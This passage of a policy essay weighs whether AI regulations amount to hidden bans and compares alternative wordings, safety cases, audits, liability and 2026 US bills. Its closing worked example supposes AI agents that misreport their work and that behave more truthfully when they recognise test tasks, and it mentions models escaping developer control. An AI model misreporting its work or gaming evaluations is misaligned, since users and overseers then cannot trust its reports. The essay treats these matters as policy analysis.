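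Rozenshtein also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. This slightly supports the suspicion of retaliation, but Hegseth did not sign the letter, and one official's satisfaction does not establish another's motive. The government's later conduct is evidence against retaliation. Fortune (2026) reports that senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington to meet White House officials by the Sunday after the order, and the controls lasted only 18 days. Even if officials wanted to punish the company, that is a different charge from disguising a ban.

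Russell's proposal is openly a conditional ban, but comparing risks still helps in judging its parts. A strict standard for systems that might copy themselves or break into other computers matches what society already demands of reactors and airliners. But a newspaper that defames someone may have to pay damages and can still go on publishing, so Russell would need to explain why a chatbot should be taken off the market for the same wrong.

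### What the accusers should show

People who call a rule an impossible ban should face similar questions, starting with whether they have shown that it cannot be met. The cannabis campaigners are a good model because they named three factors and explained why no Schedule I drug could satisfy them. That part of their case succeeded, but they failed when they objected to a demand for scientific evidence, which was hard but possible to meet.

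Some critics of AI rules have been less careful. BSA's case against AB 412 left out the developer's right to ask owners for more information. Anthropic had good evidence that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, but lacked good evidence that the government had demanded that they do so.

Critics should also say which developers cannot comply. Anthropic could not check the nationality of millions of users in an afternoon, but a company that sold only to a few hundred verified businesses might have managed it within days. Critics could accurately have called the spring 2024 version of AB 3211, the watermarking bill, "a ban on most older open-weight image models," but not "a ban on AI." *Virgo* shows that a partial ban can be serious, so describing one precisely does not weaken the criticism. The Supreme Court's complaint about *Casey* applies here too, because a critic who says a rule stops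 "many" developers should estimate how many, and how many people use those developers' products.

Critics can say what wording they would accept. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in effect when they supported AB 3211 after amendments. According to Rozenshtein, Dario Amodei wrote days before the order against Anthropic that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's objection as hostility to all regulation. But "unacceptable" needs a definition as much as "safe" does, and Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks does not define it.

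The WTO's test for alternatives is a fair way to judge alternative wordings that critics offer. A wording that is cheaper for developers but protects people less does not show that the original rule was needlessly strict. Critics also don't always have to offer the sponsors a replacement. Chouldechova's proof that two kinds of fairness conflict would be just as sound if she had never suggested which to prefer. But a company that rejects every wording, including ones it could easily meet, probably objects to the rule's aim. It is entitled to argue against that aim, but lawmakers can reasonably discount its claim that the problem is technical.

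## What regulators can write instead

When legislators learn that nobody can meet a requirement, they can usually pursue the same aim in other ways. All of these leave some risk, and they differ mainly in who bears it.

| Why nobody can comply | What a legislature could write | Who bears the remaining risk | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demands contradict each other | A choice of one demand | The people the abandoned demand protected | Lawmakers leave the choice to developers |
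| No method exists | An open ban with an exit, or a duty to use the best method there is | Under a ban, people who needed the product; otherwise users and bystanders | The exit never opens, or effort shrinks to paperwork |
| Nobody can prove compliance | A numerical limit or a reviewed safety case | People harmed within the limit | Tests do not resemble real use |
| Compliance costs too much | A duty to do what is reasonably practicable, or liability with insurance | Users, or insurers up to the policy limit | Firms exaggerate costs or cannot pay |
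| Only some developers can comply | A duty on the firm that holds the information, or a substitute duty | Customers and small firms | The firm with the information keeps it |
| The method will arrive late | A duty that starts when the method is ready | People harmed in the meantime | Nobody has a reason to finish the method |

When requirements contradict each other, someone has to choose between them. For example, a legislature that wants fair risk scores can require either equal predictive value or equal error rates, and voters can then see which group will bear the extra mistakes.

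### Bans that state when they end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the first to sign.

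Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only asked for adequate safety measures. It is still a conditional ban, though to its credit it is open about that. Critics asked how anyone could satisfy the conditions. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argued that scientists could not reach a consensus on the safety of superintelligence without developing it to some extent. The ban would therefore need an authorised place to build the technology, which he thought would be a more dangerous way to build it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended the statement as a declaration of principle that lawmakers could later turn into a detailed policy.

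That defence works for a petition but not for a statute, because someone would have to decide when a consensus exists, and the statement names nobody. The condition is at least measurable. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A law could lift the ban when, say, three-quarters of a named scientific panel judged that chance to be below a stated figure and a national vote approved. Without a body that has to decide by a certain date, the ban could last for decades, as California's nuclear moratorium has.

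An open ban denies people the technology's benefits and leaves the risk that someone builds it in another country. Politicians have begun to propose such bans anyway. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). In December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

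### Duties that wait for a method

Some laws create a duty now but suspend it until an official certifies that a method exists. One example is the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find images of child sexual abuse, including in private messages. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that the companies cannot read them. Signal said it would leave the UK rather than weaken its encryption.

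In September 2023 the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only if it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. The government insisted that its policy had not changed, and the power stayed in the Act. Companies could keep their encryption for the time being, and campaigners for children could say that the duty was in law.

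During the wait, the children whose abuse goes undetected bear the risk. The Act reduces the temptation to do nothing by letting Ofcom order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology. Gun manufacturers waited under the California and New Jersey laws, which had no such provision.

If an official grants the certificate too easily, a suspended duty becomes impossible to meet, as happened with microstamping in California. The accuracy standard also has to suit the scale of use. If a scanner wrongly flags one innocent photograph in a million, and people send a billion a day, strangers will look at 1,000 innocent private pictures every day.

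### As far as reasonably practicable

British factory law once required dangerous parts of machinery to be "securely fenced", an absolute duty much like those some people want for AI. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), a worker had injured his thumb on a grinding wheel, and the employer pointed out that a completely fenced wheel cannot grind anything. The House of Lords held that the employer had broken the law anyway. Factories kept grinding and paid compensation when somebody was hurt, until special regulations in 1970 set rules that a working wheel could meet.

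The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal had interpreted in a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. It would save an average of 10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.009 lives a year. If the regulator values a life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £18,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would excuse an employer from spending £100,000 a year on the safeguard. But if the regulator counts a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the employer must pay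 for it, because the limit is £180,000 a year.

The British record does not suggest that wording of this kind makes a rule ineffective, though many people object that it does. Deaths of employees at work fell by more than four-fifths in the four decades after the Act, although the decline of mining and heavy industry explains part of that. The burden of proof probably helps, since an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court over the wording, arguing that EU law made employers responsible without any such limit, but lost in 2007 because it had not proved its case.

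The objection has more force when an industry's own habits define what is reasonable. If no AI developer uses a safety method, a developer that ignores it can claim to match the state of the art. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable because a whole trade may lag behind in adopting available devices. A statute can adopt his rule by defining the state of the art as the best method anyone has demonstrated, whether or not competitors use it.

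Even the best available method may be too weak for a grave danger. I think the most useful formula in this debate comes from a 1978 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. German law required the precautions that the latest science showed to be necessary, and the court said that if engineers could not yet provide them, the authorities had to refuse the licence. But it also held that citizens must live with uncertainties beyond the limits of practical reason, because a demand for absolute safety would rule out almost every technology.

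 It admits that some risk will remain, and it still lets the state say no.

States have mostly chosen milder duties for AI. After the fight over SB 1047, legislators moved from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company can comply with a duty to publish a safety framework by publishing an undemanding one, which is a fair example of what the objectors fear.

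### Two absolute rules that drafters softened

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that nobody's data met. That year, researchers checked ten widely used test datasets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, with about 6 per cent wrong in the best-known image collection.

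The final Article 10(3) requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The draft's preamble had already tied completeness to the intended purpose, so the Commission may never have meant the draft's operative clause literally. A company that could have corrected its labels cheaply and did not would still breach the new requirement, and the fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But people now bear the risk that a system will misjudge them because of errors that nobody could reasonably have found.

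China softened its rule on generative AI within three months. The draft, which its internet regulator published in April 2023, required generated content to be "true and accurate" and gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden answer. The version issued in July calls for providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, and drops the retraining deadline. It also exempts systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public.

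The July measures kept an absolute ban on content that threatens state power or national unity. Providers cannot guarantee that a language model will comply with that ban either, so a Chinese standards committee set a test in 2024. A provider puts at least 1,000 questions to its model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. Chatbots can therefore reach the market even though none of them fully complies with the ban. A provider that passes the test can still face punishment for a single answer, which leaves officials a great deal of discretion.

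### Numbers and safety cases

A numerical limit works best when the rule also names the evidence that will prove compliance. Aviation regulators want the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner to be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can calculate this chance for pumps and wires from the failure rates of the parts. They cannot do so for software, because no practical amount of testing could show so low a rate. The main standard for aircraft software therefore prescribes how engineers must specify, review and test the code, instead of setting a failure rate. Regulators accepted some unmeasured risk because the alternative was to ground every aircraft that relied on software.

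American food law replaced a zero-risk rule for pesticides with one that regulators could interpret as a numerical limit. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred approval of any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and a rule that had seemed sensible began to prohibit pesticide residues with negligible risks. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to apply the clause as written. Four years later Congress replaced it, for pesticides, with "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which the agency generally took to mean a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million.

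Lawmakers who do not know what numerical limit to set can require testing first, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would. Until Congress acted on the results, the public would bear whatever risks the tests revealed. Once a limit is in force, developers may train their models to pass the test. The same could happen with Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks if a law relied on it.

When no single numerical limit is adequate, a regulator can ask for a safety case. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify the hazards, explain how it controls them and get the regulator to accept the argument. It makes sense for the operator to write the case because it knows its platform better than any inspector does.

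But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

The difficulty is worse for AI. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects the result to be "a sort of safetywashing", in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval. If he is right about the state of the science, a strict reviewer would reject every model capable enough to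 be dangerous, and the requirement would be a conditional ban. A legislature that intends such a ban should write it into the law, since reviewers will otherwise decide model by model whether to impose it.

### Who checks, and who pays the checker

Governments may lack the staff to review such arguments, so several bills rely on private auditors. An early text of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence if someone sued over an injury. People injured by a certified model would have borne much of the remaining risk. The text of AB 1405, from the same year, required auditors to enrol with the state, set rules on their independence and gave the public a way to report misconduct.

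The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers at the federal level. Under the bill's earlier version, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, they would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The article's reason for licensing verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests is that "the tests don't exist yet". The article expresses hope that competing verifiers will invent them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules.

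NetChoice, an industry group, objects that such audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A more serious danger is that auditors will please whoever pays them. Economists tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less.

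There may be little need for a market in testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a blueprint for federal rules, points out that there are only about five leading developers and that government testers might be faster and more independent. It warns that a testing requirement will be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI is short of staff, a law that allows release after a deadline will let models out untested, and a law that requires CAISI to finish first will keep them off the market for reasons unrelated to safety.

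### Liability, insurance and substitutes

A legislature can also let developers release what they like and make them pay for the damage. Liability requires no proof of safety in advance, so it doesn't set a standard that developers can't meet. It works poorly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million and the victims bear the rest.

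Regulators can require AI developers to carry insurance, which would help cover the damage from an accident. American nuclear plants have had to carry private insurance since 1957, and the owners of all the plants now contribute to a shared fund if one has a serious accident. The law also caps their total liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above that cap. To cover AI, an insurer would first need a rough estimate of how likely an accident is. If no insurer will sell a policy, requiring one stops releases as effectively as a ban, so legislatures should check that cover is available before they require it.

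Regulators need to write the standard of liability just as carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that the blueprint it reviewed states liability for severe harms as a single principle and leaves others to make it workable.

Other rules replace the impossible demand with a feasible one that serves the same interest. When nobody can remove a false story about someone from a model's weights, an output filter can keep it out of the chatbot's answers. In copyright, German courts had held that people who taped music at home owed composers money, but no one could find out who was taping what without searching homes. In 1965 the legislature put a levy on tape recorders instead and shared out the proceeds. An Indian government committee proposed a similar scheme for AI in December 2025, a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully obtained work and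 require them to pay royalties into a common pool.

Such a scheme doesn't require anyone to trace a model's answer to its sources. But it disadvantages creators who would rather have refused permission, and those whose work contributes more to the models than the sharing formula reflects.

### What Congress has been offered

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced models, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. None of these proposals is law. They differ most in what a developer must show before release and in who has to act to stop a model.

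| | Before release | What stops a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The developer needs approval | The lack of approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | The model must meet standards that the government sets | An order from the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standard | A government decision to block a dangerous model |
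| Anthropic's draft | No safety standard; outside evaluators assess developers periodically | A federal judge's order, at the Commerce Department's request |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law that puts the burden of proof on the developer. Whether anyone could get a licence would depend on the criteria and on how convincing the verifiers' evidence had to be. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does, and developers have continued to release models under that arrangement. This suggests that requiring approval need not amount to a ban, though a less friendly official could make it one.

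The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Representative Celeste Maloy, its one Republican backer, said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her description is modest, but officials would set the actual standards later, and these could range from ones every careful developer meets to ones that none can. A developer could at least challenge an impossible standard in court, because an agency would have written it.

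The draft would also let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Complying with a speed limit is easier than proving safety, since a company can always go slower, but someone has to define the speed. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that no one yet knows what slowing the frontier would mean in practice. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would be delayed 18 months. The delay gives officials time to write standards that developers can meet, though Hashim and colleagues think it is far too long at the present pace of AI.

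Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care that would require companies to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks" (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A developer can have a goal without reaching it, so this would be the easiest standard to satisfy. The government could still block models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

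### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, reverses the MONITOR Act's presumption by allowing a model to be released unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. The government would have to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

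Under the draft, evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then go to the federal court in Washington, D.C. No other department or official could suspend a model, as The News International explains in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

California's SB 53 uses similar figures to determine which risks a company must assess and report, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit the government's power to act. A model that would certainly injure 40 people would fall below the draft's threshold. A model with a 1 per cent chance of helping someone kill a million people within the next five years has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, but it might also fall below the threshold because a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent.

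Small differences in such definitions matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws count only harm from a "single incident", while another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, leaves those words out. With a $1 billion threshold, a thousand separate cyberattacks costing $2 million each would pass it under the draft's wording but not under the state laws' wording.

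*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects safety advocates' objections to the draft. The judge would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the draft would override several state laws that might have filled the gap.

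TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling its proposals "sensible policies". The company has a reasonable case for involving a judge. In June the government took two of its models off the market with a letter that gave no reasons, and a court hearing would have forced officials to give some. But the draft goes much further than a right to be heard. Its high thresholds, the word "imminent" and the independent judge together make a dangerous model hard to stop even when officials have good evidence. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

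The draft sets no safety standard that a model could fail, so no developer could call it impossible to meet. It is an extreme example of how a law can avoid becoming a hidden ban, but the public may lose the protection that a standard would provide.

### One clause written four ways

Suppose a bill contains this clause: "No developer may release an AI agent that gives its user a false report of its work." Two agents are on the market, and each handles a million tasks a day. The hasty agent gives a false report in one task in 200, because its developer left out a cheap safeguard that others use. The careful agent has every known safeguard and still gives a false report in one task in 2,000. The clause forbids both, along with every other agent anyone knows how to build. Its sponsors could replace it with any of the following:

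- **Open ban:** "No one may release an AI agent until the regulator finds that it gives a false report in fewer than one task in 100,000. The regulator must decide within six months of receiving test results, and publish its reasons."
- **Delayed duty:** "One year after the regulator certifies a method that keeps false reports below one task in 100,000, every developer must use that method or an equally effective one."
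- **Duty of effort:** "A developer must reduce false reports as far as is reasonably practicable, using the best methods that anyone has demonstrated, and must be able to prove that it has done so."
- **Numerical limit:** "A developer may release an AI agent only if an independent laboratory gives it 20,000 varied tasks and finds no more than 12 false reports."

| Wording | Hasty agent | Careful agent | False reports a day from the two agents |
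|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0 if enforced |
| Open ban | Forbidden for now | Forbidden for now | 0 |
| Delayed duty | Allowed for now | Allowed for now | 5,500 |
| Duty of effort | Must add the safeguard | Allowed | About 1,000 if the safeguard makes the hasty agent as reliable as the careful one |
| Numerical limit | Forbidden | Allowed if it passes | 500 if the careful agent passes |

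The open ban has the same immediate effect as the original clause, but a developer can see how to end it. About 300,000 test tasks without a false report would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an agent had met the condition. The delayed duty protects nobody until a method exists, and it must come with a research budget or a duty of best endeavours.

The numerical limit allows 12 false reports because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would average 20 in the test and have only about a 4 per cent chance of making 12 or fewer. The careful agent would average 10 and pass about four times in five, while the hasty agent would average 100 and have practically no chance of passing. If developers could repeat the test until they passed, even an agent that failed once in 1,000 tasks would eventually pass, so the rule would also have to limit retakes. An agent that recognised the laboratory's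 tasks might also report more truthfully there than at work.

Under the duty of effort, the careful agent stays on sale with 500 false reports a day. That may be acceptable if the agent books restaurants. If it manages insulin pumps, the objection that softer wording has made the rule ineffective is correct, because the developer has done everything practicable and patients are still in danger. The sponsors could answer the objection by adding a sentence based on the reasoning in the Kalkar case: "If the false reports that remain would put lives in serious danger, the regulator must forbid the agent's release, even if no better method exists."
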